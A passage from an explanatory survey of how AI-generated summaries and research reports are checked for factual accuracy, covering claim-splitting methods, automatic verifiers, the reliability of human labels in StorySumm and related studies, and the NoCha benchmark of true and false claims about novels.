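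Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, measured how much the choice of splitter matters. They took biographies of 500 people written by each of 12 models and split them in several ways. The methods produced between 20.0 and 42.3 claims per biography, counting only those that the original sentence supported, and *FActScore* results for the same biographies varied with the method. Wanner and colleagues prefer the method that yields the most claims, since errors can be located more exactly in smaller pieces. That makes sense for an editor looking for errors, but it is risky for scoring because it also rewards splitting one fact into four.

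### Three repairs and how they were tested

Song and colleagues' VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, skipping opinions, advice and fiction. Each claim should describe one event or state, with the details of time and place needed to identify it. The model's input includes up to three sentences before the one it is splitting and one after, so that it can replace pronouns with names.

Three raters compared the claims that VeriScore and SAFE extracted from 120 texts, and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgments (93%). Their task was to choose the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, which is what VeriScore aims to produce. The test therefore confirms that VeriScore's filter for verifiable claims works, but not that its final verdicts are more accurate. The filter extracted only about three claims per hundred sentences from AI-written stories, so it would need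 changing before use on plot summaries.

A claim can still be ambiguous after its pronouns are replaced with names. Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, give the example of a biography that credits the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson with a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. The claim "Ann Jansson won a medal" looks true, because another woman of that name did win one. Gunjal and Durrett propose "molecular" facts, which contain enough detail to identify their subject but as little as possible beyond that, since the source must support every added detail. GPT-4 Turbo first decides whether a name is ambiguous and what kind of detail would identify the person, such as a profession or a birth year. It then adds that detail to the claim.

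The test used 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and rested on the right person's page. Overall, verdicts were correct for 68.7% of atomic facts, 74.7% of molecular facts, and 76.2% of claims rewritten under a plain instruction to add context. On unsupported claims, molecular facts did best, with 38.8% correct, against 33.6% for the plain instruction and 22.4% for atomic facts.

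Adding context can also introduce errors. When two other methods rewrote claims in a separate experiment, between 1.7% and 9.6% of the rewritten claims contained unnecessary details that could make a supported claim look unsupported. In a novel, the missing detail is more often a time than a profession. The claim "Romeo is unmarried" needs a time because it is true only until the end of Act 2.

Metropolitansky and Larson, who also developed VeriTrail, designed a splitter called Claimify. It first removes anything unverifiable from a sentence, then looks for words or grammar with more than one possible meaning. If the surrounding text doesn't settle the meaning, Claimify drops the whole sentence, including any parts that were clear. Otherwise, it splits what remains into claims and puts any inferred context in square brackets. Dropping ambiguous sentences avoids false verdicts but leaves those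 sentences unchecked.

The tests compared Claimify with VeriScore, SAFE and a fourth splitter called DnD on 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot. The original text supported 99% of the claims from both Claimify and VeriScore, 97% of those from SAFE and 89% of those from DnD. But Claimify's claims covered 88% of the verifiable details in the answers, while VeriScore's covered only 56%, so a text could pass VeriScore's check with many of its errors never examined. GPT-4o split the answers and made these judgments, and the researchers agreed with it on about 94% to 97% of the samples they reviewed.

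Metropolitansky and Larson also devised a better test for missing context than asking people whether a claim "stands alone". They add as much context to the claim as the text provides, search for evidence on both versions and check whether the verdict changes. With evidence from Google, it changed for 11.5% of Claimify's claims, the lowest rate of the four splitters, and for 11.9% to 13.0% of the others'. Some of these changes may come from the search returning different pages rather than from missing context.

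A checker can also reach the right verdict from irrelevant evidence. For example, a splitter might extract "Miller has been described as an architect" from a sentence that describes someone named Miller as the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies. The checker could then confirm the claim with a page about a different Miller who designs buildings.

### When splitting helps a verifier

A good split helps automatic checking only if it leads to better verdicts. Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, tested this by having verifiers judge texts both whole and in pieces, then combining each verifier's scores for the pieces into one verdict on the whole text. The table gives balanced accuracy for three ways of splitting. WiCE is a splitter from 2023, and AlignScore is the weakest of the three verifiers.

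| Text and verifier | Not split | VeriScore | WiCE | *FActScore* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims from Wikipedia, AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.3% | 56.9% |
| Claims from Wikipedia, MiniCheck | 80.0% | 74.7% | 76.8% | 71.1% |
| ChatGPT answers, MiniCheck | 56.8% | 59.0% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| ChatGPT answers, GPT-4o mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 64.4% | 57.9% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that splitting tends to help weak verifiers and hurt strong ones. Their results don't fully fit this pattern, since VeriScore's split raised the balanced accuracy of GPT-4o mini by two points. More notably, the FActScore method, which cut the texts into the most pieces, did worst in three of the four rows.

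Part of the reason is that each additional fact gives the verifier another chance to make a mistake. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced the verifier of that name, tests a strict rule under which a claim passes only if all of its atomic facts pass. If a verifier accepts 95% of true facts and its mistakes are independent, a true claim checked whole passes 95% of the time, but one split into four facts passes only 0.95⁴ ≈ 81% of the time. Under this rule, splitting made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy, had mixed effects on smaller verifiers and cost two to four times as much. Hu and colleagues used a gentler rule, the harmonic mean of the scores, but one very low score can still make the whole text's score low.

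The other part is bad splitting. Hu and colleagues looked at texts that the verifier judged correctly as a whole but incorrectly once they were split. They found lost causal links, vague pronouns, needless fragments and changed meanings. They then had a model check each split for these faults and revise it. For the ChatGPT answers, this raised the result for the *FActScore* split from 57.9% to 67.0%, slightly above the 65.3% for unsplit text. Bad splitting therefore caused most of the drop in that case.

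Later work mostly supports this reading. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports that splitting a claim improves verdicts only when each piece comes with evidence chosen for it. Giving every piece the same evidence did not reliably help and sometimes made verdicts worse. In *The Warrant Gap* (2026), forcing short claims into a fixed form (who, what, when, where, why and how) reduced accuracy, while a method that split only as far as the claim required was about as accurate as not splitting.

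When a complex claim is left whole, verifiers tend to accept it on evidence for only some of its parts, according to an error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026). Splitting can work well on suitable material. *VetScore* (2026), a method for checking answers to veterinary questions, includes a manual review of 120 splits. Eleven had faults, mostly minor, and correcting them barely changed the scores.

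None of these experiments used summaries of novels. Plot summaries are probably harder to split than veterinary advice, because so much of their meaning depends on the order of events and what caused them. Matching each piece with its own evidence may also work poorly for claims about order and cause. One passage can show that Romeo marries Juliet and another that he kills Tybalt, but a verifier needs both to tell which came first. Checking the original sentence as well as its pieces would catch some of these errors, but would require an extra verdict per sentence.

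### Checking AI-written research reports

Splitting a text into claims has become a standard way to check the output of "deep research" systems, which search the web and write long reports with citations. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) scores such reports on 50 tasks, partly by checking their claims against the sources they cite. The reports contain too many claims for people to check routinely; people extracted 728 from just two of them.

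In DEER, GPT-5 mini receives the full report and extracts claims from 20 sentences at a time. It also records where the support for each claim should be, such as a citation in the same sentence or one given earlier. In one example, a sentence cites a source for the efficiency of a new solar cell, and the next attributes the gain to the cell's layers without a citation. DEER traces the second sentence back to the first and checks it against the same source. Han and colleagues estimate that this raises the share of source-based claims that DEER can check from 62.5% to about 91%.

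DEER does not check claims that need a source but have none. These claims lower a report's evidence coverage score but not its factuality score, so a report can state an invented fact without a citation and still score as fully factual. The extraction step also misses some claims. At the settings used, it found 91% of those that people had extracted from the two reports.

DEER's verifier checks claims only against the cited pages, so it can't distinguish invented claims from those with the wrong citation. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by rechecking each failed claim against everything the system retrieved. On 100 tasks chosen because they tend to produce errors, six systems fabricated 10% to 15% of their claims and gave the wrong source for another 7% to 21%. These rates depend on the automatic checker. Two people labelled about 8,800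 pieces of the systems' work, agreeing with a kappa of 0.83, but Zhan and colleagues then used those labels to improve the checker over three rounds, so the labels can't be used to test it independently.

Han and colleagues compared their verifier with people who had read the sources. Two evaluators with relevant expertise checked 100 claims against the cited pages. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.80, and they settled their differences by discussion. They found 82 claims supported and 5 unsupported. The other 13 were presumably claims whose cited page would not open, which had a separate label.

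On the 87 claims with a clear verdict, the verifier was right 77.0% of the time. Answering "supported" every time would have been right 94.3% of the time. The published accuracy and F1 score together imply that the verifier accepted 65 of the 82 supported claims and correctly flagged 2 of the 5 unsupported ones. Its recall on unsupported claims was therefore 40%, but with only five cases, the 95% confidence interval is about 5% to 85%.

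Han and colleagues recognised this problem and added false claims to the test set by negating supported ones or changing their numbers. The verifier scored 88.5% on the enlarged set. These artificial errors are probably easier to catch than real ones, because an altered claim contradicts its source, while a real unsupported claim may concern something absent from the source. Estimating recall on real errors to within ten percentage points would take about 100 unsupported claims. At the rate in this sample, people would have to check roughly 1,700 claims to find that many.

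## StorySumm and related studies: how many errors people miss

The comparisons so far have assumed that people who have read a text judge claims about it correctly. *STORYSUMM*, a 2024 study of short-story summaries, tested that assumption by having different people check the same summaries in different ways. Together, the checks found errors in 60 of 96 summaries, while the usual procedure alone found 35 of those.

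StorySumm uses 32 stories by amateur writers from Reddit, averaging 767 words, each summarised in about a paragraph by three models. A summary failed if any detail misrepresented the story or had no support in it. Comments on the story's themes did not count.

The share of summaries that passed varied widely with who judged them. In a first trial, which seems to have covered only the 33 summaries by older models, four workers from Mechanical Turk (Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks) and four freelancers from Upwork judged each summary as a whole. A summary passed if at least three of the four people in a group accepted it. The Mechanical Turk workers passed 97% of the summaries, the freelancers 64%, and the researchers, doing the same task, 45%.

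### Three checks of the same summaries

The researchers then ran three checks on all 96 summaries. In the sentence check, three freelancers judged each sentence, and a summary failed if at least two of them rejected the same one. In the expert check, three of the researchers judged each summary as a whole and discussed their differences until they agreed. In the assisted check, GPT-4 listed possible inconsistencies, and three other freelancers considered each one before judging the summary.

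To merge the results, the researchers included every error reported in the sentence and expert checks. They reviewed the errors reported in the assisted check by hand and removed any that weren't real errors. The counts below are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

| Check | Summaries failed | Share of the 60 flawed summaries found | Flawed summaries found by this check alone |
|---|---|---|---|
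| Sentence check | 35 | 35 (58%) | 2 |
| Expert check | 43 | 43 (72%) | 4 |
| Assisted check | 65 | 50 (83%) | 6 |

The freelancers in the sentence check agreed almost perfectly, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two judges) of 0.85. Most studies would have taken labels like these as the truth, but the freelancers missed 25 flawed summaries. High agreement shows that people apply a standard in the same way, but they can also overlook the same things. The experts all agreed on only 46% of the summaries before their discussion, yet they found more flawed summaries than the freelancers did.

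The errors that everyone caught tended to concern the main events, while the others were often small. In one story, a woman approaches a man who turns her down, and his husband then calls her a Karen. The summary attributes both actions to the first man, and only the assisted check caught this error.

GPT-4's suggestions also misled people. One suggestion was that a character named Hope was not the victim of a curse, because the curse was aimed at her father. The freelancers accepted this, although Hope suffers under the curse too. Of the 65 summaries that failed the assisted check, 15 had no real error. Critiques by Claude did worse, and freelancers who read one before judging the 33 older summaries had a balanced accuracy of 49%, no better than guessing, compared with 74% for freelancers who had no help.

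Even 60 is probably too low a count of the flawed summaries. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population from two samples by multiplying the sample sizes and dividing by the number of animals that appear in both. The same method can be applied here. The sentence check failed 35 summaries and the expert check failed 43, with 24 in common, which gives an estimate of 35 × 43 / 24 ≈ 63 flawed summaries. This assumes that the two checks find errors independently, but in practice both catch the obvious ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

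### Automatic methods against the merged labels

The best automatic method, FABLES with GPT-4 judging each claim, marked 45 summaries as containing errors. Measured against the freelancers' sentence check, 24 of those verdicts were right and 21 were false alarms, but against the merged labels, 35 were right and 10 were false alarms. About half of the apparent false alarms were therefore for summaries that did contain an error, though not necessarily the one the method had flagged.

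The merged labels also exposed more of its misses. Of the 51 summaries that the method passed, the freelancers had accepted 40, but only 26 were free of errors according to the merged labels. The two changes nearly cancelled out, so balanced accuracy fell only from 67% to 65%. Asking a model whether the summary matched the story worked less well, with 58% for GPT-4 and 54% for Claude 3. Depending on the method, between 18% and 97% of the summaries passed, compared with the 37.5% that should have passed according to the merged labels.

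The merged labels are less useful for comparing models with people. The experts had a balanced accuracy of 69% against the freelancers' labels, barely above the FABLES method, and 86% against the merged labels. Much of that rise occurs because the merged labels include every error the experts reported, so none of their reports could count as a false alarm.

### Errors that depend on interpretation

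Some of the errors are debatable. One summary introduces "a small terrier named Tomorrow", and only the experts objected. In the story, the dog hears someone promise to see him tomorrow and concludes that Tomorrow is his name. A reader can infer that it isn't, but adopting the dog's point of view is hardly a serious misreading.

Subbiah, Kim and colleagues (2025) re-examined the same summaries in *Is the Top Still Spinning?* to see how much of the disagreement came from such cases. Two of them marked every sentence whose truth depends on interpretation. These included most of the sentences originally labeled unfaithful. In one summary, for example, aliens abduct a man, while the story mentions only strange figures.

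Three freelancers gave the same verdict on 73% of the models' sentences and 76% of those written by graduate students, so such disagreement is not limited to AI writing. The researchers then had Claude 3.5 write clear and ambiguous versions of claims. The freelancers were unanimous on 56% of the clear versions and 27% of the ambiguous ones. If they had picked one of two verdicts at random, they would have been unanimous 25% of the time. When a model rewrote the original sentences to remove ambiguities, agreement rose by 21 percentage points.

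Ambiguity therefore explains only part of the gap between the checks in *STORYSUMM*, because people also disagreed on many of the clear claims. Subbiah and colleagues attribute much of that disagreement to mistakes by the freelancers.

### Smaller units and partial checks

Most research on long summaries includes no human judgments of them that could be checked for errors. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 162 papers from 2018 to 2022 that tested summarisers on data sets with summaries averaging at least 150 words. In 101 of the papers, nobody evaluated any summaries by hand, and in another 17, people judged only short ones, which together make up 73% of the papers. Of the other 44, only 12 reported how much the judges agreed, and only two released the judgments. In 37 of the 44, people judged each summary as a whole.

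Krishna and colleagues compared rating a whole summary on a scale with marking each of its clauses as supported or not. In the clause method, a summary's score was the share of supported clauses. Three people judged each of 120 summaries, some of science fiction stories and some of biomedical articles. Marking each clause reduced the standard deviation between judges, on a 100-point scale, from 18.5 to 6.8 for the stories and from 11.8 to 7.3 for the articles.

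These figures probably overstate the benefit. The whole-summary ratings of the stories came from an earlier study with other judges, so some of the difference may come from the change of judges. Averaging also hides disagreement about which clauses are wrong. If one judge rejects the first two of ten clauses and another rejects the last two, both give the summary 80 points and the deviation is zero, although they disagree about every error.

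Judging every clause takes a long time, so Krishna and colleagues tested whether judging half would be enough. They drew random halves from the full set of judgments and compared the summary rankings they produced with the ranking from the full set. Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, was between 0.78 and 0.89. Ignoring ties, 89% to 95% of pairs kept their order. Some of this agreement is automatic because each half is part of the full set. Using half the judgments also raised the standard deviation between judges by 30% to 40%.

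Checking a random half of the clauses can therefore replace a full check when the aim is to rank summaries that contain many errors, as most did at the time. It is much less reliable for approving a single summary. If one of twenty clauses is false, checking a random half will miss it half the time.

Reading only part of the source looks less promising. Three of five judges told Krishna and colleagues that highlighted passages were not enough and they had to read the whole document. The other two said the highlights were sometimes enough for the stories. In a separate test, the researchers planted errors in 50 clauses by swapping names or adding negations, and mixed them with 50 unaltered clauses. People judged 93% correctly without highlights and 92% with them, even when the researchers had picked the highlighted sentences by hand.

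### Authors judging summaries of their own stories

*Reading Subtext* (Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) asked writers to rate summaries of their own short stories, which they could do without reading the stories again. Nine experienced writers supplied 25 stories of up to about 9,900 tokens. The stories were unpublished, so no model could have seen them or any discussion of them. GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 70B summarised each story, except for two that Claude refused. A writer needed 5 to 10 minutes to rate the summaries of a story, while the researchers needed 60 to 90 minutes to read a story and review its summaries.

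The authors rated faithfulness from 1 to 4, where 4 meant that everything was correct. They gave a 4 to 44% of GPT-4's summaries, 30% of Claude's and 8% of Llama's. Many errors concerned things that the stories only imply. In one story, a narrator on a mountain says, "The cold settled into me", and the author meant that the narrator dies there. In the summary, the narrator decides to stay.

That example also shows a weakness of authors as judges. They know what they meant, whether or not they wrote it, and another careful reader might have accepted the summary. Each story had only one judge, so we can't tell from the study which errors were about the text and which were about the author's intention.

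The model judges were far more lenient than the authors. Given the same questions and the full story, Claude gave 85% of the summaries the top mark for faithfulness, while the authors gave it to 27%. GPT-4 gave the top mark to 64% of its own summaries, and the authors gave it to 44% of them. GPT-4's faithfulness ratings correlated with the authors' at 0.37 and Claude's at 0.05, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The FABLES method reached 0.29. It found about 99% of claims faithful for each of the three summarisers, so it could not detect that the authors considered Llama much worse. These judges date from the winter of 2023–24, and newer models may do better.

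The authors were not entirely strict either. After rating the summaries, seven of the nine highlighted individual errors. They marked an average of 0.89 faithfulness errors in summaries they had rated completely correct, almost the same as the 0.87 in summaries they had rated one point lower. A few summaries with many errors could account for some of this, but the authors evidently did not always use the top rating to mean that every detail was right.

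### Does one false sentence make a summary false?

Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) suspect in *Averaging Bias* that this kind of leniency is widespread. Suppose a summary of *Romeo and Juliet* has three sentences: "Romeo kills Tybalt. The Prince banishes Romeo from Verona. Romeo goes to Padua." The first two are true, but the third is false because Romeo goes to Mantua. Scoring true sentences 1 and false ones 0 gives 1, 1 and 0.

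Most benchmarks count a summary as unfaithful if it contains a single error, so its score is the minimum of its sentence scores, here 0. But a person who reads the summary as a whole may think it mostly right and pass it, which is closer to taking the average, here 0.67. Zhang and colleagues call this tendency averaging bias.

The researchers had five models with downloadable weights judge each summary sentence by sentence. Most of the benchmarks record only one label per summary, so the researchers correlated that label with the minimum and with the average of each model's verdicts. AggreFact-CNN consists of news summaries, AggreFact-Other mostly of answers to questions, and DiverSumm of summaries of reports, papers, news and meetings. HaluEval pairs news summaries with versions that contain invented material. Each cell gives the correlation with the minimum, then the correlation with the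 average.

| Judge | AggreFact-CNN | AggreFact-Other | DiverSumm | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.22 / 0.24 | 0.07 / 0.18 | 0.46 / 0.41 | 0.26 / 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.27 / 0.27 | 0.11 / 0.21 | 0.38 / 0.41 | 0.31 / 0.40 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.39 / 0.41 | 0.19 / 0.24 | 0.40 / 0.41 | 0.39 / 0.47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.25 / 0.23 | 0.14 / 0.17 | 0.33 / 0.28 | 0.31 / 0.40 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.20 / 0.21 | 0.15 / 0.18 | 0.15 / 0.29 | 0.14 / 0.26 |

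The average fits the labels better for all five judges on AggreFact-Other and HaluEval, and for three of five on the other two, often by very little.

The average has an advantage when the judge is imperfect, however, because one wrongly rejected sentence lowers the minimum to 0 but changes the average only slightly. Zhang and colleagues prove, for a simplified model of the judges' mistakes, that the minimum would still fit better if people followed the strict rule and the judge's error rate were below a certain limit. Any error rate under 50% is low enough on DiverSumm and HaluEval, but the limit is 17.5% on AggreFact-CNN and 32.2% on AggreFact-Other. When the researchers labelled sentences from 25 summaries per benchmark, every judge's error rate was below the limit. The paper states that the 95% confidence intervals are too, but in its own figures they cross the limit for all five judges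 on AggreFact-CNN and three on AggreFact-Other.

The labels are a bigger problem. Nobody judged the HaluEval summaries. The benchmark treats the original news summaries as faithful and the altered versions, which ChatGPT wrote, as unfaithful, so the clearest result in the table isn't evidence of how people judge. In some of the data behind AggreFact, people marked individual errors and the strict rule was applied afterwards, so those labels can't reflect an overall impression. More than half of the sentences sampled from AggreFact-Other were fragments or too unclear to judge. The correlations are weak evidence that people average.

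The study's manual review is better evidence that approved summaries contain errors. Zhang and colleagues reviewed up to 25 summaries per benchmark that were labeled faithful but contained at least one sentence that all five models had rejected. They checked each of those sentences.

| Benchmark | Approved summaries in which all five judges flagged a sentence | Flagged sentences confirmed as errors |
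|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 2% | 10 of 13 (77%) |
| AggreFact-Other | 40% | 22 of 28 (79%) |
| DiverSumm | 7% | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| HaluEval | 14% | 24 of 27 (89%) |

Some of these errors are clear, such as a summary that puts Barcelona six points ahead when the article says the manager is six games from winning the title. Others are leftovers from web pages, such as an invitation to click for more Manchester United news, which most people would sensibly ignore. The researchers did the reviewing themselves and labelled only sentences that the models had already flagged. However, requiring all five models to agree probably leaves out many errors.

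People also miss errors within single sentences. Zhang and colleagues split sentences that people had approved into atomic facts, and all five models rejected at least one fact in 13.9% of the sentences from one data set and 9.8% from another. The researchers checked ten sentences from each and confirmed four errors in the first set and five in the second. In one case, a summary reported unanimous support for a resolution, but the source recorded only that "the ayes have it".

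The summaries average only two to four sentences on three of the benchmarks and about eight on DiverSumm, so the study cannot show how often people miss a false sentence in a long summary of a novel.

### How human leniency affects a verifier's score

The counts from *STORYSUMM* show how missed errors affect a comparison between people and verifiers. A perfect verifier would fail exactly the 60 flawed summaries. It would disagree with the freelancers' sentence check on the 25 they missed, so its raw agreement would be 74% and its balanced accuracy about 80%. A verifier that copied the freelancers, including their misses, would score 100% on both. Anyone choosing between the two by agreement with people would pick the worse one, and training a verifier on such labels would teach it to miss the same errors.

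When a verifier disagrees with a person, the verifier is therefore not always wrong. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) rechecked human labels on two sets of news summaries where GPT-5 Mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash disagreed with the label. When both models contradicted the label, two of the researchers sided with the models in 15 of 21 cases on one set and 55 of 63 on the other. The two could see the models' explanations, and *STORYSUMM* found that such explanations easily persuade people. But they sided with GPT-5 Mini in only 4 of the 22 cases where it alone contradicted the label, so they were not simply deferring to the models. A fairer test would have people recheck the disputed summaries without knowing which verdict came from a model.

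Human labels are still useful, because people are much more reliable when they judge a single, clear claim. Agreement on Karpinska and colleagues' paired claims was 97.4%. In *LongNovel* (2026), which also uses paired texts, agreement ranged from 0.82 to 1.00 depending on the type of error. People can agree because they missed the same errors, as the freelancers did. But Karpinska and colleagues' readers deliberately wrote the false claims, so the correct answers were known. They were also known for the planted errors in *LongEval*, where accuracy was 93%.

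Such claims are easier to judge than real errors, because their writers made them clearly true or false. The FABLES labels fall somewhere in between. Readers judged one claim at a time, which should limit oversights, but the claims came from real summaries and often depended on interpretation. Some of the 31 claims that were labeled faithful but rejected by Claude 3 Opus may therefore be errors that the book's only reader missed.

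## NoCha: readers write true and false claims about novels

Unlike FABLES, where readers judged claims written by models, NoCha (short for "a novel challenge") has models judge claims written by readers. Karpinska and colleagues collected these claims in pairs, one true and one false. Other readers gave the intended label for 97.4% of the claims they checked, while the best model, GPT-4o, judged both claims correctly in 55.8% of pairs (chance is 25%).

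### How the readers wrote the pairs

NoCha has 1,001 pairs of claims about 67 books, all recent except four classics such as *Little Women*. Eighteen freelancers and five volunteers, three of them researchers on the project, wrote the claims. They usually wrote a true claim first and then changed as little as possible to make it false. A model supplied one of the two claims in about 30% of pairs.

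The true claim had to be beyond dispute. The false one had to be partly true and hard to check, so random name swaps did not qualify. In one false example from the instructions, Martha marries an art broker despite her romance with a man named Patrick. She does marry the broker, but the romance begins later. Only the link between the two events is false, and a program that splits claims into atomic facts misses this kind of error.

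Writers earned $3 to $5 a pair and produced six to ten pairs an hour. The whole set cost $3,330, not counting the time of two researchers, who each spent about 160 hours reviewing the claims and corresponding with the writers. Together, the researchers spent about 19 minutes on each pair.

The readers chose which claims to write, so the scores do not estimate how often a verifier would make mistakes on an ordinary summary. The readers were told which claims were difficult for models and asked to write more of them. They also found it much harder to write good pairs after the first 10 to 15 for a book, so the claims are probably skewed toward the events that readers remember best.

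Each model received the whole book and one claim, without the other half of the pair. The prompt asked for a short explanation, then a verdict of true or false, and told the model to answer "false" if any part of the claim was wrong.

### A pair from *The Tainted Cup*

NoCha's website publishes one pair in full, about Robert Jackson Bennett's fantasy mystery *The Tainted Cup*. Someone finds a "reagents key" in a wooden chest belonging to a character called Rona. In the true claim, another character, Nusis, cannot work out what type of portal the key opens, despite her professional skills. In the false claim, she uses those skills to identify the portal type. The reader who wrote the pair explained that the object is actually the cure for a kind of poisoning, not a key, so Nusis has no portal to identify.

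One model rejected both claims. A test containing only the false claim would have marked it correct. But its reason for rejecting the true claim was that the key did not come from Rona's chest, which is wrong. Both claims mention the chest, yet the model raised this objection only to the true one. Its two answers therefore contradict each other, so the correct one is poor evidence that the model had followed the plot.

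The same inconsistency can lead a model to accept both claims. The narrator of Benjamin Stevenson's *Everyone on This Train Is a Suspect* hints early on at how the first victim will die. A model accepted the true claim about this, citing the hints, but then also accepted the false claim that there are no such hints until chapter 11. A model gets no credit under pair accuracy in either case.

### Comparing 97% with 56%

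The readers' 97.4% is the share of single claims they judged correctly (148 of 152), whereas GPT-4o's 55.8% is the share of pairs it judged correctly. GPT-4o judged 76.7% of single claims correctly, about 21 percentage points below the readers. The paper reports that readers judged 72 of 76 pairs correctly (95%), but it describes only two disputed pairs, which would make the score 74 of 76 (97%). Either way, the gap by pair is about 40 points.

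In one of the disputed pairs, the second reader remembered a couple as engaged for three years instead of two and so got both labels wrong. In the other pair, about *The Great Gatsby*, the person who wrote the claims made the mistake by confusing the book with a film of it.

The models went wrong in a different way. Karpinska and colleagues report how many true claims, false claims and pairs each model got right, which is enough to work out what happened in the pairs it failed. The table gives the results for the six commercial models, with the last four columns showing shares of all pairs.

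| Model | Single claims right | Both right | Accepted both | Rejected both | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77% | 56% | 22% | 20% | 2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 73% | 49% | 33% | 15% | 3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72% | 48% | 12% | 36% | 4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69% | 41% | 14% | 42% | 2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 68% | 40% | 17% | 39% | 4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 65% | 34% | 17% | 44% | 4% |

GPT-4o failed 273 pairs, and in 258 of them it gave two contradictory claims the same verdict. In the other 15, it called the true claim false and the false claim true, as someone who misremembers a fact does, like the reader with the engagement.

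Part of this difference comes from the test. The new readers judged both claims in every pair, so they could notice that the claims contradicted each other and accept only one. The models judged each claim separately. If GPT-4o had had to pick one claim from each pair, choosing at random when it gave both the same verdict, it would have got about 77% of pairs right. Comparing that 77% with the readers' roughly 97% is a fairer way to judge how much more a reader knows about the book. The 55.8% is more relevant to someone who plans to use the model as a verifier, because the claims in a real summary don't come paired with contradictory ones.

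Most of the models in the table also leaned heavily towards one answer. Claude 3 Opus judged both claims true in a third of pairs, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged both false in 42%. Only GPT-4o was about equally accurate on true and false claims.

A verifier's bias toward answering "true" or "false" can change completely from one set of claims to another. When GPT-4 Turbo was given whole books in FABLES, it caught 41% of false claims and wrongly rejected 7% of true ones. On NoCha, it caught 79% and wrongly rejected 43%. It was about equally good at telling true claims from false ones, with a balanced accuracy of 67% in FABLES and 68% on NoCha, but it answered "false" much more readily on NoCha. This may be partly because it was instructed to reject a claim if any part was wrong, and partly because the true claims were difficult. A false-alarm rate measured on one set of claims cannot be used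 to correct a verifier's results on another.

Some models judged fewer pairs than others. GPT-4o could process only the shorter books, which left it 617 pairs, and Google's interface blocked about half of the claims, probably because of copyright. On the 354 pairs that all six models judged, GPT-4o scored 58.2% and the ranking stayed the same. The five models with downloadable weights all scored below chance, and the best of them scored 22.5%.

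### Claims that need the whole book, and books with invented worlds

To find out what made a pair difficult, Karpinska and colleagues had four readers label the evidence scope of 121 pairs from eight books, meaning how much text is needed to check a claim. A sentence-level claim, such as the claim that Trey, Ace's son, welcomes Sonya to the manor, needs one or two consecutive sentences. A passage-level claim needs up to three or four paragraphs. If the two claims in a pair had different scopes, the pair got the wider one.

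Of these pairs, 12% could be checked with a sentence or two from the book, 40% needed a passage and 48% needed the whole book. Together, the six commercial models got 59.8% of sentence-level pairs right, 47.6% of passage-level pairs and 41.6% of whole-book pairs. Even the sentence-level pairs were far harder than needle tests, in which GPT-4 Turbo almost always finds a planted sentence.

The evidence for a steady decline is thin, partly because there were only 15 sentence-level pairs. Accuracy differs significantly between sentence-level and whole-book pairs (p = 0.03), but not between passage-level and whole-book pairs (p = 0.96). Not every model follows the pattern either. Gemini 1.5 Pro got 12 of 13 sentence-level pairs right and 10 of 23 whole-book pairs, while GPT-4 Turbo did better on whole-book pairs (20 of 44) than on passages (9 of 34). The data support the conclusion that a claim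 is easier to judge when a sentence or two can settle it.

Eight books is also a very small sample, given how much results vary between novels. *Beyond Linear Context* (2026) used a small model to answer questions about thirty novels. The model's accuracy per book ranged from 0% to 100%, with a median of 53%. Eight other books could have produced quite different gaps between the three groups.

The commercial models' accuracy also varied by genre, from 56.4% of pairs right for historical fiction to 46.8% for contemporary fiction and 38.8% for speculative fiction, which includes fantasy, science fiction and ghost stories. Karpinska and colleagues suggest that models can use what they know of the real world when a novel is set in it, whereas the rules of an invented world exist only in the text. Length is unlikely to explain the differences. The speculative novels are the longest on average,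 but the models did better on the historical novels than on the contemporary ones, which are shorter.

Contamination is a more serious rival explanation. The historical group has only 67 pairs, and it includes classics that the models must have been trained on. GPT-4o got 11 of 15 pairs about *The Great Gatsby* right (73%) and 15 of its other 22 historical pairs (68%), so familiarity with that one novel does not explain its score. The gap between speculative fiction and the other two groups is statistically significant, but the gap between historical and contemporary fiction is not.

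### The effect of surrounding text

Four of the books are collections of stories or essays, so Karpinska and colleagues tested the same claims twice, once with the whole collection and once with only the piece that the claim was about. Claude 3 Opus got 26 of 69 pairs right with the collection and 44 with the single piece. On the 25 pairs that every model judged both ways, GPT-4o improved from 12 to 18 and Claude 3 Opus from 8 to 18. Only Gemini 1.5 Flash did not improve. The surrounding text therefore caused many of the mistakes, but not all, since the best models still got 7 of the 25 pairs wrong when given only the relevant piece.

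The commercial models showed no clear relation between a book's length and their accuracy, although longer novels might be expected to be harder for the same reason. Readers may write different kinds of claims about long books, which would hide an effect of length. The collections avoid that problem because the claims stay the same.

Retrieval also removes surrounding text, but it removes evidence too. When GPT-4o was given only the five excerpts that best matched a claim, it got 28.2% of pairs right, barely more than chance. It got 44.1% right with 25 excerpts and 49.7% with 50, which make up about 17% of an average book. Most of the loss in accuracy was on true claims. GPT-4o rejected two-thirds of them with five excerpts, presumably because the excerpts left out the supporting passage, compared with 22% when it was given the whole book. GPT-4 Turbo's false alarms in FABLES followed the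 same pattern.

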